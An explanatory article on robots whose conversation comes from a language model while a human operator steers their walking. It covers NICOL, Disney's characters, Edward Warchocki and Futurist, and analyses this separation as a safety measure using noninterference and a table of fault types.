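# Talking robots steered by people: separating language-model dialogue from human-controlled walking

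## What are the parts of a talking robot that a person steers?

Some robots at events and in public places hold conversations without human help while a person decides where they go. A large language model, a program trained on text, generates the robot's replies, usually on a remote server. The person, called the operator, stands nearby and steers with a hand controller much like the ones for video games. Engineers can build the talking and walking systems almost independently. That independence matters because a language model sometimes produces unexpected sentences, which are usually a smaller problem than an unexpected step by a machine that weighs as much as a child.

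A talking robot that a person steers has two parts. The *dialogue channel* is everything between the robot's microphone and its loudspeaker, including the language model. The *movement channel* is everything between the operator's hand controller and the robot's motors.

For example, a visitor at a trade fair might ask a humanoid robot where she can get a coffee. The robot tells her that the nearest stand is past the stairs on the left. An operator a few metres away then pushes a control stick forward, and the robot walks off towards the next group of people. The robot's answer and its walking are controlled independently, though to the visitor it seems that one character listened, answered and left.

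### How the question becomes an answer

The first part is the microphone. The G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, is 1.27 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms, and has four microphones and a 5-watt loudspeaker, according to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor. With several microphones, software can favour sound from one direction, which helps in a noisy hall. The software then has to detect when the visitor has finished speaking, usually by waiting for a silence of a set length. If the wait is too short, the robot cuts off people who pause to think, but a long wait makes it seem slow.

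At this stage, the microphones also pick up the robot's own voice, which could make the robot answer itself. Khan, Chandola and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ROS to Support LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction*, prevented this by suppressing the audio input while their system speaks, but this means the system misses anything a visitor says to interrupt it. (ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a common set of software for passing messages between the programs on a robot.)

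A speech-recognition program then turns the recording into text. The text leaves out tone of voice and pointing unless other software adds them, and the program passes any recognition mistakes to the next stage. Khan and colleagues quote a conversation at the welcome desk of a hearing clinic in which part of a patient's question reads "who will make it I might be able to see", apparently a garbled way of asking which staff were available. The reply gave the opening hours but didn't mention the staff, so the patient had to ask again.

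A language model needs more than the transcript, because it keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Each time, the software must send it everything relevant in one piece of text, called the prompt. Allgeuer, Ali and Wermter (2024) wrote the dialogue software for NICOL, a research robot at the University of Hamburg with a head, two arms and a table in front of it, and they print much of its prompt in *When Robots Get Chatty*. A program that they call the chat manager assembles the prompt. It starts with a character description, which covers the robot's name, who designed it, where it is and its two five-fingered hands, and includes an instruction to answer questions as well as possible. The conversation so far comes next. Before each new question, the chat manager inserts any change in the surroundings, such as a banana that has appeared on the table. It also wraps the visitor's words in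 a reminder to answer as NICOL in the first person. Allgeuer and colleagues write that the reminder was not strictly necessary, but that the model fell out of character less often with it.

Khan and colleagues add a longer memory. Their software cuts documents into short passages and stores them in a searchable database. For each question, it adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. At the trade fair, a passage might be a line from the floor plan. Face recognition supplies the name and role of a speaker the system has on file, and another program estimates mood from the sound of the voice. The prompt can also include the robot's position, as coordinates for a developer or as "near the kitchen" for a visitor. In this design, the robot's position can therefore affect what it says, but the conversation does not move the robot.

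The language model also returns text. NICOL's chat manager sorts this text into parts to say aloud, parts to carry out as movements, and asides in parentheses or asterisks, which stay in the conversation history but are not spoken. A speech synthesiser turns the spoken parts into sound, and the loudspeaker plays it so the visitor hears where the coffee is.

Some of this can happen outside the robot. NICOL recognizes speech locally, but its chat manager sends the prompt to a language model on a server. Khan and colleagues ran a fairly small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a dedicated machine with one graphics card, and report that larger models took noticeably longer to reply. A walking robot has limited battery power and little room for hardware, which are good reasons to run the language model on a server. Balance control has to run on the robot, because a robot that waited for a distant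 computer before correcting a stumble would fall.

### How the stick becomes a step

When the operator beside the pillar pushes the stick, a radio link sends the robot a value for how far it has moved. Software turns that value into a *velocity command*, a request to move forwards or sideways, or to turn, at a given speed. The *locomotion controller*, software on board the robot, converts this command into joint movements and keeps the robot balanced. The joint motors carry out the movements.

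*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), a Disney paper, describes such a chain in unusual detail. An operator directs a two-legged robot live through an "animation engine", software that blends several sources of movement. The robot is 0.66 metres tall, weighs 15.4 kilograms and has two movable antennas on its head. The operator holds a Steam Deck, a portable games console with two sticks and a screen, which communicates with the robot over two radio systems at once in case one fails. While the robot walks, the left stick sets the forward speed and turning rate, and two triggers set the sideways speed. The top speeds are 0.7 metres per second forwards, 0.4 sideways and roughly 100 degrees per second in a turn. The software halves every velocity command unless the operator holds down another button.

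Most of the skill in walking sits between that command and the motors. As Grandia and colleagues describe it, the onboard software first slides an imaginary marker across the floor at the commanded speed. It keeps the marker within a fixed distance of the robot's torso, so a robot that somebody holds back does not build up metres of path to catch up on. Fifty times a second, a neural network receives the velocity command together with the robot's own condition: where the torso is relative to the marker, how it leans and moves, the angle and speed of every joint, and the network's last two outputs. The network returns a target angle for each joint. Further software interpolates between these targets to feed the motors 600 times a second, and each leg motor computes a torque τ from the formula

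τ = k_P (a − q) − k_D q̇

where *a* is the target angle, *q* the measured angle, *q̇* the speed at which the joint is turning, and k_P and k_D are constants. The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, the second like a damper that keeps it from swinging past. (The real motor also has friction and a maximum torque.)

The operator therefore controls walking through three numbers. The operator cannot set any of the robot's ten leg joints, because the network does not accept leg positions as commands.

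Disney's engineers did not write rules for where the robot places its feet, but trained the walking network by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot practised in parallel for about two days on a single graphics card. The simulator rewarded them for matching an artist's version of the walk, moving smoothly and staying upright, and shoved them at random with forces of up to 150 newtons. The engineers then froze the network, so it does not keep learning at public events. Grandia and colleagues report about ten hours of running at such events, with up to three robots at a time and no falls. That is the developers' own count, and ten hours is not long, but the robots kept their balance without an operator controlling it.

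A human-operated robot may still use machine learning to walk. The person picks a direction, and a learned program determines where each foot lands and can affect when it lands. If the operator tells the Disney character to stop while one leg is in the air, the walking network completes the step, and a separate standing network takes over once both feet are on the ground. The G1 has a standing mode in which, according to MYBOTSHOP, the robot steps if the stick moves or if something disturbs its balance, so a shove can make it step even when nobody is touching the controller.

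Even when a person remotely controls the whole body, this division largely remains. In *CHILD (Controller for Humanoid Imitation and Live Demonstration)* (2025), a humanoid copies the pose of a jointed device that the operator moves by hand. In its locomotion mode, the operator closes one gripper for a second to turn a leg of the device into a joystick, and the leg's hip angles set the forward, sideways and turning speeds for a walking controller. Otherwise the commanded velocity is zero. The steps can also be generated in different ways. *Interactive Design of Stylized Walking Gaits for Robotic Characters* (Hopkins, Wiedebach and colleagues, 2024) used procedural animation, in which rules generate the movement, to give three robot characters, one in hardware and two in simulation, a happy or a sneaky walk. The operator again commanded velocity with a joystick.

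### Layers of movement in Disney's characters

A character robot that stands perfectly still looks switched off, but an operator using only their thumbs cannot steer it and make it blink, nod and make eye contact at the same time. Disney's animation engine therefore builds each pose from three layers. The first is a background animation that runs constantly and supplies blinks and small antenna movements. On top of that, the operator can press a button to trigger a short clip, such as a yes, a no or an anxious look. The joystick layer comes last and adjusts the result, for example by turning the head or setting the walking speed.

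To avoid a jerk when a clip starts, the engine mixes the background pose c_bg with the clip's pose c_trig:

c = (1 − α) c_bg + α c_trig

Here α rises from 0 to 1 over 0.35 seconds and returns to 0 before the clip ends. (For body orientation, the engine uses the equivalent average for rotations.) The eyes and antennas blend in 0.1 seconds, so the face changes just before the body. The stick's input is added to the blended motion, so an operator can point the robot's gaze at someone who has asked a question, trigger the nod, and hold eye contact throughout.

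A jump, a dance and a tantrum are larger performances, and each has its own neural network. Once one begins, the sticks have no effect until it finishes.

This robot has no dialogue channel. Its voice is a set of sound clips that the operator triggers or that play with an animation. Bystanders still asked Grandia and colleagues how the robot knew what they were saying, though only the operator could have been listening.

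Disney later used the same three layers for a walking robot of the snowman from the *Frozen* films, which Müller, Knoop and colleagues describe in *Olaf* (2025). The clips now include spoken lines, and the joystick sets gaze and walking velocity. The voice consists of recordings by the films' actor, Josh Gad, according to Theme Park Insider's *Let's meet Disney's new Olaf and find out how he works* (2026). The controller may also depart further from the operator's commands, because the small motors in Olaf's slim neck overheat under the weight of his head. In a test with the head tilted upwards, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds. Müller and colleagues therefore gave the network the motor temperatures as an additional input and penalised overheating during training. The resulting controller follows the commanded gaze closely while the motor is cool, then brings the head towards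 level as the temperature approaches 80 °C, even if the operator wants Olaf to keep looking up at a tall guest.

Christen, Müller and colleagues (2025) replaced the operator with a model in *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation*. They recorded less than an hour of an expert steering the earlier two-legged character around people, then trained the model to predict the expert's stick movements and button presses from the person's position relative to the robot. A motion-capture studio supplied that position, using markers on the robot and on a hat the person wore. The predicted commands enter the same animation engine as the operator's. Twenty people who tried the system struggled to tell the model from the operator in simple interactions. The model also worked on a humanoid robot without further training, because that robot had the same operator interface. The system used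 no language model, and a motion-capture studio is very different from a crowded hall. The result is still directly relevant to talking robots, because a velocity command is a few numbers, and the locomotion controller responds to them in the same way whether they come from a person or a program.

### How a language model could come to move the robot

A language model can only produce output, so another program must act on that output for it to affect the world. A *tool call* is structured output that a language model uses to start a function in other software, such as one that makes the robot wave or take a step. The developer gives the model a list of the available functions, with their names and inputs. When the conversation calls for one, the model writes its name and inputs in an agreed format. An ordinary program detects that format and runs the matching function.

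The language model can call four functions on NICOL, which change its facial expression, turn its head towards an object, point at an object, or pick one up and hand it over. If a visitor asks to see the banana, the model generates a sentence, a call to the pointing function and another sentence. The chat manager then has the robot say the first sentence, point, and say the second. Each call is a function name in angle brackets. Allgeuer and colleagues chose this format because language models are trained on a lot of computer code and reproduce such patterns reliably. They call adding another action "trivial" because it only has to be listed in the prompt, though the code that performs it must already exist.

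MYBOTSHOP's software for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot has one service that takes commands to wave, shake hands, sit and set a walking velocity. A separate service makes the loudspeaker read out text. One example in the manual requests 0.3 metres per second for two seconds, which should move the robot about 60 centimetres forward. Programming these movements takes modest effort. Robonomics' *The First Two Weeks of Working with the Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot* describes how a team of engineers got their new robot to walk, sit and stand from Python scripts within two weeks. The robot finally moved after they added one line of code.

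Suppose the developer of the trade-fair robot now wants it to accompany visitors to the coffee stand. She writes a function called "walk", which takes a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration and passes them on as a velocity command. She also adds a line to the prompt to explain that "walk" moves the robot and is for visitors who want someone to show them the way. When the same visitor asks the same question, the microphone, speech recognition and prompt assembly work as before, but the reply now contains both a sentence and a call to "walk". The chat manager runs the function, which sends a velocity command to the locomotion controller.

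After that, the robot handles the command as it would a push on the stick. The controller keeps the robot upright even if the path leads into a pushchair. In Disney's character, at least, the network's inputs describe the robot's own body and the command, not obstacles. The operator had been responsible for watching where the robot was going. If the operator pushes the stick while the function is running, the outcome depends on the software that handles competing commands. MYBOTSHOP's package, for example, includes a program that collects velocity commands from several sources and ranks them by priority.

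### Who speaks and who steers

Who chooses a talking robot's words and who chooses its path are separate questions, but publicity tends to run them together. In November 2026 Disney presented the Anzellans, three small *Star Wars* characters. On the company's site, Moss's *Meet the Anzellans* (2026) says they "think for themselves in real time". The headline of blooloop's *Disney unveils AI-powered robots that can interact with guests autonomously* (2026) makes a similar claim, while TechSpot's *Disney's new Star Wars robots use AI to react to guests* (2026) adds that they cannot go off-script. These descriptions are compatible, since software can select a character's reactions within limits that its writers have set. But "autonomously" could refer to the voice, the gestures or the route, and a robot can be autonomous in any one of these without the others.

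The table sorts robots by both questions. Whoever selects the words counts as the speaker, so Olaf is in the upper row even though its voice is recorded. The G1 entry combines two functions that the manual documents separately. NICOL stays at its tabletop, so "steering" it means moving its head and arms.

| | **A person steers** | **Software steers** |
|---|---|---|
| **A person speaks** | Olaf: an operator triggers recorded lines and sets the walking velocity with a joystick (Müller and colleagues) | A Unitree G1 that follows a stored map while a person types the sentences for its loudspeaker (MYBOTSHOP) |
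| **Software speaks** | The trade-fair robot: a language model answers the visitor, and an operator walks the robot away | NICOL: a language model generates the replies and starts the head and arm movements by tool call (Allgeuer and colleagues) |

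## Which robots work this way, and how well is that documented?

The trade-fair robot is an invented example, but a few real robots seem to work the same way. The best documented is Edward Warchocki, a Unitree G1 that Bartosz Idzik and Radosław Grzelaczyk have shown around Poland since early 2026. It has ridden buses, ordered food at a McDonald's and held a press conference in the Polish parliament. In April a video of it chasing wild boars across a car park made it famous abroad. According to Euronews' *Humanoid robot chases wild boars in the Polish capital Warsaw* (2026), its body comes from China and its "bubbly personality" from Poland. Almost everything published about the software comes from interviews with the two owners.

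### What Edward's owners have described

According to the Greek news site iefimerida, Edward could walk but not talk during its first few days outdoors, and people were afraid of it. Idzik, a software developer, then connected the robot to a language model that could hold live conversations in Polish. Edward's walking therefore cannot have depended on the language model in those first days, though the owners could still have linked the two later.

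In March, Idzik and Grzelaczyk talked about the project on the radio station VOX FM. Drawing on that interview, the Polish tabloid Super Express wrote that Edward ran at the time on two independent systems, one for movement and one for interaction with people, and that putting everything together had taken over two hours. These statements are in the newspaper's own words, and it quotes the owners directly only on other subjects.

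The short building time makes the claim easier to believe. Robonomics' engineers worked for days before their own scripts could move their G1 at all, so someone who built a talking character in an afternoon probably left the manufacturer's walking software and hand controller unchanged. This is an inference, and it applies only to the robot as it was in early March.

In the Financial Times' *Humanoid robot chases wild boars off the streets of Warsaw*, Grzelaczyk described a proprietary system with a large language model that gives Edward "a completely autonomous way of communicating with people". A database serves as the robot's memory, and GPS supplies its position. If the position goes into the prompt, it can affect what Edward says, as in Khan and colleagues' system. Two systems that share information in this way are not fully independent, even if only one of them can control the motors.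 Grzelaczyk also told the newspaper that "we never know exactly what he will say", which is a good reason not to let the language model's output control the robot's walking.

TVP World, the English-language channel of Poland's public broadcaster, reported in April that Edward navigates with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It can walk by itself or by remote control. But in public, "the team stays close and keeps it under manual control for safety", according to the channel, quoted in ThePrint's *Poland's newest influencer is a robot. He's chasing boars, speaking in Parliament* (2026). Idzik gave the same reason in remarks that iefimerida published in August. He and Jake Cooperstein, who owns a G1 in Miami, usually steer their robots remotely because they worry that a malfunction could hurt a passer-by.

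### Is somebody really steering?

Blaze Media's *Why is a Chinese robot chasing wild boars in Poland?* (2026) reports the opposite, that nobody controls Edward remotely and it operates mostly on its own. Blaze Media took this from the technology site Interesting Engineering, and Edward's owners did not answer its request for comment. The article also quotes Grzelaczyk's remarks to TVP World about older people who love talking to the robot, but it doesn't mention the manual control that TVP World reported.

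The owners are more believable here, because a robot that chases boars on its own is a better attraction than one that a man steers from a few metres away, so they had little reason to invent an operator. Their claim that Edward *can* walk autonomously deserves more caution, because they have a commercial reason to make it. According to ThePrint, their company, MERA Robotics, offers robots with its software for logistics, security and retail, where a robot that needs its own operator would be much less useful. The claim is technically plausible, since MYBOTSHOP's software lets a G1 follow a stored map. But walking safely through a crowd is much harder than walking a mapped route, and TVP World's report, as ThePrint relays it, mentions no occasion when Edward did either autonomously.

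Universe Magazine's *Not Boston Dynamics* (2026), which relies on the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the safety arrangement more vaguely, as a team "on standby" at public appearances in case something unexpected happens. A standby team could be watching a robot that chooses its own path, which would not be manual control. TVP World's version is more specific and agrees with what Idzik said months later, so it is probably the better description.

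Somebody probably steered Edward towards the boars, but the owners have described only what usually happens, so their statements cannot establish that a person was steering in any single video.

### What "independent" leaves open

Super Express's sentence is consistent with several designs. The talking and walking programs could run on separate computers with no connection between them, or side by side on the robot without calling each other. With MYBOTSHOP's package, for example, a developer can access both programs, and one new function would be enough to connect them, as it was for the trade-fair robot. Most journalists, and visitors who talk to Edward for ten minutes, would not notice a difference between the two designs.

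Knowing whether Edward is a basic or a programmable G1 would narrow this down. Unitree does not allow buyers to modify the basic version, according to iefimerida, which is one reason Cooperstein paid $66,000 for an education edition instead of $13,500 for the basic robot, before duties, shipping and taxes. If Edward were a basic G1, the language model would have no ordinary software route to its motors. The Financial Times puts Edward's price at about $25,000, which could be the price of a basic robot after shipping and tax or of a cheaper programmable one. Universe Magazine describes MERA Robotics integrating its own operating system, MERA OS, into Unitree's platform, which suggests that Edward is programmable.

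It is also unclear where the language model runs. Grzelaczyk told TVP World that Edward is connected to a "local AI model" and to broader sources of information. "Local" could mean that the model runs on the robot or on a computer nearby, or even that the model is Polish, since the Financial Times calls the software "locally developed". The broader sources might be a larger language model on a server, or just a web search. Universe Magazine reports that the local model is connected to the lidar scanner, which would make it part of the robot's navigation and perhaps not part of the conversation at all. This may be an error introduced in retelling, but if it is accurate, "AI model" refers to different programs in different reports and does not always mean the chatbot.

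The language model may not produce every sentence either. Universe Magazine promises advertisers that Edward "always sticks to the agreed-upon message". That is hard to reconcile with the owner never knowing what the robot will say, unless it speaks freely in the street and reads out prepared lines for sponsors. A G1 can do both with MYBOTSHOP's speech service.

### The blog with the clearest description

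Robots In Life's *Bartosz Idzik Built a Robot Personality in Two Hours* gives the most explicit account of the whole arrangement. In this version, a human operator controls all of the robot Edward's movement with a joystick, while the conversation is fully autonomous, with no operator input.

Much of the article is guesswork, however. It bases a detailed design for the whole dialogue channel on one remark by Idzik to the Polish outlet Obserwator Gospodarczy, that he wrote "a system for automatic prompting of this robot" and combined his own software with commercial products. The article says the commercial part is "almost certainly" a language model on a server, perhaps OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The design is plausible, mainly because it would fit nearly every dialogue channel, including NICOL's.

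The site also contradicts itself. According to Robots In Life's profile page *Edward Warchocki*, a man named Jan Warchocki operates the robot in Warsaw, and Edward started out doing household tasks and became famous for helping to make pierogi in the family kitchen. That account does not mention Idzik or Grzelaczyk. The operator's surname is also suspicious, because the robot's owners made it up. According to iefimerida, they took "Edward" from Grzelaczyk's dog Eddie and "Warchocki" from the Polish verb for growling.

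Robots In Life is useful for finding Idzik's interview, but it adds no evidence for the joystick. The evidence is the TVP World report and Idzik's later remarks, both of which describe remote control without naming the device.

### Two owners, many articles

Edward has been covered in at least five languages, but most of the coverage relies on two men describing their own product on several occasions. ThePrint and the Romanian broadcaster B1 TV both relay TVP World, and the Croatian newspaper Večernji list relays the Financial Times. Polskie Radio's *Humanoid robotics in Poland* (2026) is another interview with Idzik. The two men have been consistent about who steers, which gives the claim some support, but repeating it in more outlets does not test it.

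The owners' commercial interest has also grown. In March they told VOX FM that Edward was a non-commercial initiative, meant as a kind of joke. By April, companies were renting the robot for events, and a watch retailer had supplied it with a diamond-set Rolex. Adam Bednarek, a columnist for Spider's Web, lists ice cream, drinks, school backpacks and a fruit purée with Edward's image in *Daliście się nabrać na robota Edwarda* (2026). He argues that the owners used politicians to gain credibility while the politicians used the robot to advertise light regulation. All this gives the owners a reason to emphasise how freely Edward talks and how carefully they supervise it, though it doesn't make their account of the controls false.

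"Edward" may also now be more than one robot. In April, B1 TV reported that all the videos showed the same robot. By August, according to iefimerida, MERA Robotics had twenty humanoids, most of them G1s, and every one in Poland shared Edward's personality. Others worked in the Middle East and South-East Asia as different characters. The owners' statement in March about two independent systems may not apply to robots they set up later, or to how a team in another country operates them.

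### Futurist in New York

Faraday Future, an American electric-car company, sells a life-sized humanoid called Futurist for $89,000. In October 2026 its chief technology officer, Hong Rao, brought the robot to Brooklyn Bridge Park. He steered it with a small remote control while explaining the company's plans to reporters, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC*. The robot walked around the park, danced with visitors and sang to children.

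This is better evidence about steering than the general statements about Edward, because it names the person holding the remote control and gives the place and time. It is weaker evidence about speech, because IBTimes UK calls the robot "AI-powered" without explaining what produced its voice in the park, and a song for children could easily be a recording.

The language model appears in a report of a different outing, on 3 December, when Futurist walked down Fifth Avenue among lunchtime crowds. An AFP story, published as The Straits Times' *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over sceptical New Yorkers*, describes a "built-in ChatGPT" that can help children with homework. The robot tried to answer some of the spectators' questions, but it stood silently in front of a puzzled hot dog seller and gave AFP no comment. It can respond to voice prompts "when properly set up", which may explain the silence.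 AFP does not say whether anyone was steering it. Given the Brooklyn outing, a person with a remote control probably was, but that is a guess based on a different day. CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets*, about an October appearance in Manhattan, does not identify an operator either.

At the end of its Fifth Avenue appearance, Futurist sat down in its travel case, described aloud what it was doing, leaned back and lifted its ankles level with its head. The words matched the movements, so something must have coordinated them. The simplest explanation is a stored routine that contains both, like the clips in Disney's animation engine. If so, a robot with ChatGPT built in can still say some things without it, and its speech and movement can be separate during a conversation but linked during a performance.

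Few people are likely to meet a Futurist for now. The company's executive chairman, Jerry Wang, told AFP that it had sold around a dozen full-sized robots. CBS News reports a company forecast of nearly 2,000 deliveries in the first full year, and the company's product range starts at $299.

### Cases with half the evidence

In August 2025 a Unitree R1, a cheaper humanoid than the G1, walked through Manhattan to promote a fund that invests in robotics companies. It posed for selfies, picked up a hot dog and tried on trainers in a shop. Kurt Knutsson of Fox News reported that the robot was under remote control during the walk, although buyers can program it. The dealer RoboStore supplied the robot, and OpenMind provided its software. Knutsson describes no conversation, so his report documents only the human steering, and it is unclear whether the robot also talked.

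It is also unclear whether Cooperstein's robot, Brickell Clanker, uses a language model. The iefimerida article mentions one that lets "the robots" converse freely, but this follows a description of Idzik's fleet. The article does quote Cooperstein on steering his robot from within a crowd that does not realise he is controlling it. He charges $800 to $1,200 an hour to bring it to parties and company events. It came with about twenty gestures and fifteen dance moves, and adding more requires some technical knowledge.

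Even less is known about Rizzbot, which wears a cowboy hat and flirts with people on the streets of Austin, Texas. Tech Brew reports that it runs on the same G1 hardware as Edward and Brickell Clanker, so it could also combine language-model dialogue with human-controlled walking. But a G1 can also follow its owner's scripts, and a person may be speaking for Rizzbot through a microphone. Neither Tech Brew nor iefimerida identifies who steers Rizzbot or what generates its lines, so it isn't a confirmed example of this arrangement.

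The table separates the two Futurist outings because the evidence for each is different.

| Robot | Who steers | What generates speech | Who says so | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Warchocki (Unitree G1), Poland, 2026 | The owners' team, usually, when in public | A language model with the owners' own software | The owners, through ThePrint, Financial Times, Super Express and iefimerida | Whether any software route connects speech to the motors; where the language model runs; which lines are prepared |
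| Futurist, Brooklyn, October 2026 | Hong Rao, with a small remote control | Not reported | IBTimes UK | Whether ChatGPT was in use |
| Futurist, Fifth Avenue, December 2026 | Not reported | Built-in ChatGPT, at least for voice prompts | AFP, in The Straits Times | Whether anyone steered; which speech was part of a stored routine |
| Unitree R1, Manhattan, August 2025 | A person with a remote control, not named | Not reported | Knutsson | Whether the robot held conversations |
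| Brickell Clanker (Unitree G1), Miami, 2026 | Jake Cooperstein, usually | Unclear | Cooperstein, through iefimerida | Whether it has a language model |
| Rizzbot (Unitree G1), Austin | Not reported | Not reported | Tech Brew, for the hardware only | Both who steers and what speaks |

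## What safety is the separation meant to provide?

Idzik and Cooperstein steer their robots by hand for safety, but this protects people from the talking software only if a conversation can't move the robot without the person steering it. The safety claim is therefore only that no sentence the robot hears or generates can by itself make it take a step.

Many failures are possible even if that claim is true. The robot may send a visitor to the wrong exit, or walk into a pushchair because its operator was looking at a phone. A sentence may also persuade a person to do something that makes the robot step, which is why the claim needs the words "by itself".

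Two designs can put a person in charge of the walking. Under *exclusion*, the language model has no route to the motors. Under *override*, the model can move the robot, but the operator's input takes precedence. Only exclusion can satisfy the claim, because a robot with an override can start walking in response to something a visitor said, and the operator then has to notice and react before it reaches anybody.

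### A definition from computer security

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) precisely defined this kind of separation, which they called *noninterference*, to deal with secrets on shared computers. Suppose an officer who works with secret files and a clerk without clearance use the same machine. If anything the officer types can change what appears on the clerk's screen, a secret might leak. The test is to take a record of everything both of them typed, delete the officer's lines and run the rest again. If the clerk's screen always shows the same thing as before, the officer does not interfere with the clerk. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, states it more generally as a rule that no action in one part of a system may influence later outputs that another part sees.

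In a talking robot, the dialogue channel takes the officer's place and the motor commands take the place of the clerk's screen. Goguen and Meseguer did not write about robots, so this application is an engineering analysis and not a finding of theirs. Let *j* be the joystick input, *s* the readings from the robot's body sensors, *d* everything that passes through the dialogue channel, and *u* the commands to the motors. Each letter stands for the whole history up to the present, because a locomotion controller may also use its own earlier outputs. In general,

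u = f(j, s, d)

and noninterference requires that

f(j, s, d) = f(j, s, d′)

for any two conversations d and d′. The conversation then drops out of the formula, and u depends only on j and s. One visitor might ask for coffee and another might order the robot to run at her. If the operator's thumb and the robot's body do exactly the same in both cases, the motors must receive the same commands. (For a robot that gestures while it talks, u can only mean the leg commands.)

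The definition of separation only rules out the robot's speech influencing its movement. Edward's GPS position can still go into its prompt, because that lets movement influence speech. Super Express described Edward as two fully independent systems, but the safety claim doesn't require that much separation.

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes on the 1982 paper, distinguishes a model of the system, a policy it must satisfy, and a verification that it does. For the robot, the policy can be written in one line. The model is harder because it has to include every program on the robot and every connection between them. A developer could also record j and s once and replay them in simulation with thousands of different conversations. A single difference in u would prove interference, but identical results would not show that the next conversation is harmless. Proof that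 no connection exists is therefore stronger evidence of safety than a long record of conversations during which the robot stood still.

### How a sentence can still lead to a step

The locomotion controller takes two inputs, and it runs on hardware that needs processor time, electricity and often a network. A conversation can reach the motors through a software connection of its own, through either input, or through the hardware. With *r* for these shared resources, the formula becomes

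u = f(j(d), s(d), d, r(d))

and each d on the right is a way for the claim to fail.

The d that stands alone is a software connection, such as the "walk" function that the trade-fair robot's developer added. It breaches noninterference outright.

The operator creates a different link, j(d), by listening. When the robot offers to show a visitor to the coffee stand, a polite operator will walk it there. The software still satisfies noninterference, since the same stick movement would have produced the same motor commands if the robot had said nothing, but the combined system of robot and operator does not. People usually want the conversation to have this influence. John Rushby's SRI report *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* (1992) extends the definition to policies in which A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may not influence C directly. For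 a talking robot, the conversation may influence the operator and the operator may influence the motors, but nothing may bypass the operator. How much safety this provides depends on the operator's judgement.

Bystanders can change the body sensor readings, s(d). Suppose the robot jokes that it loves hugs, and a child runs up and grabs its arm. The sensors register the pull, and the locomotion controller makes the robot step to stay upright, as a G1 does in its standing mode. The joke has then led to a step even though the software worked correctly.

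The last term, r(d), covers speech software that slows the walking software or deprives it of resources without sending it a command. Disney's walking network has 20 milliseconds to produce each set of joint targets. If a language model on the same processor delays one set, the motors keep following the old targets in mid-stride. The G1's 5-watt loudspeaker probably draws too little power to disturb the supply to its leg motors, but a language model running on board draws far more. If the model runs on a server, its traffic may compete with the hand controller for the same radio band. The 1982 paper describes a computer by its states, operations and outputs, so its definition will miss a motor command that is correct but late unless an engineer counts the time of each command as part of the output.

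Developers can rule out a software connection between dialogue and walking and give the walking software its own processor, but they cannot stop an operator from listening to the conversation or a child from running up for a hug. In a crowd, the claim of separation can therefore hold only for the machine, not for the people involved.

### Which faults disappear, and which are new

The table compares a robot whose language model controls its walking, with nobody at a hand controller, to a robot under exclusion. The *link-loss timeout* is how long a robot keeps acting on the last command after it loses the controller's signal.

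| Fault | The language model walks the robot | An operator walks the robot | Effect of the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reply: the model describes a staircase as a ramp | The robot may lead the visitor onto the stairs | The robot gives wrong directions, and the visitor may follow them | Removes the robot's step, but not the bad advice |
| Misheard command: "don't come here" becomes "come here" | The robot may approach someone who wants to keep a distance | The robot gives an odd answer | Removes the fault as a cause of movement |
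| Server failure | New commands stop arriving, perhaps in mid-walk | The robot falls silent, but the operator can still steer it | Removes the fault as a cause of movement |
| Operator error | Does not arise | The robot walks wherever the stick sends it | New fault |
| Lost signal from the hand controller | Does not arise | The robot follows its last command until the link-loss timeout ends | New fault |
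| Balance failure | The robot falls | The robot falls | Fault remains |
| Motor fault | A leg may give way or jerk | A leg may give way or jerk | Fault remains |

The separation helps most with language errors, which are hard for a developer to predict because visitors can say anything and the model can answer in many ways. A server failure is easier to handle, even without the separation. The trade-fair developer's "walk" function includes a duration, so the robot would stop by itself when that time ran out.

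In exchange, the robot depends on a person and a radio link. This is probably a good trade in a crowded hall, where the operator can see a pushchair that the "walk" function can't detect, though that depends on how often operators make mistakes. A robot with an override can have every fault in the table, because its model can start a step and its operator can steer the wrong way, although the operator can also correct the model.

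One loss missing from the table is that, under exclusion, visitors cannot stop the robot by voice. If the robot walks towards a visitor, she will probably shout "stop". Her shout goes to the language model, which might apologise and promise to stop while the robot keeps walking. Only the operator can act on what she said. A developer could let the word "stop" set the commanded speed to zero. This would breach noninterference, but only by halting the robot, which is usually safe. However, anybody in the hall could then halt the robot, and so could a loudspeaker announcement.

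Balance and motor faults have received more research than the separation of dialogue from walking. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most of them concern physical safety, including collision avoidance and control after a fall or a hardware failure. Fewer deal with cybersecurity, which would include whether speech software can reach the motors.

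### Stopping a machine that falls over without power

A 35-kilogram robot such as the G1, moving at 2 metres per second, carries a kinetic energy of

½ × 35 × 2² = 70 joules

That speed is a slow jog, and the energy is about that of a 7-kilogram bowling ball after falling one metre. The energy grows with the square of the speed, so at the 0.3 metres per second in MYBOTSHOP's example command it is less than 2 joules. Injury also depends on which part of the body the robot hits and whether its motors keep pushing after contact.

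A fall can release more energy than a collision. If the same robot toppled like a rigid pole 1.27 metres tall with its weight spread evenly, its centre of mass would drop by about 0.64 metres and the fall would release roughly 220 joules, three times as much as in the jog. Its head would hit the floor at about 6 metres per second. A real robot bends as it falls, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but it could land on anyone within about 1.3 metres.

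An *emergency stop* is a control that brings a machine to a defined stopped state regardless of other commands. On a bench saw, it can cut the power. It is hard to design one for a biped, or two-legged robot, because a biped uses its motors to stay upright even when standing still. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to remain balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

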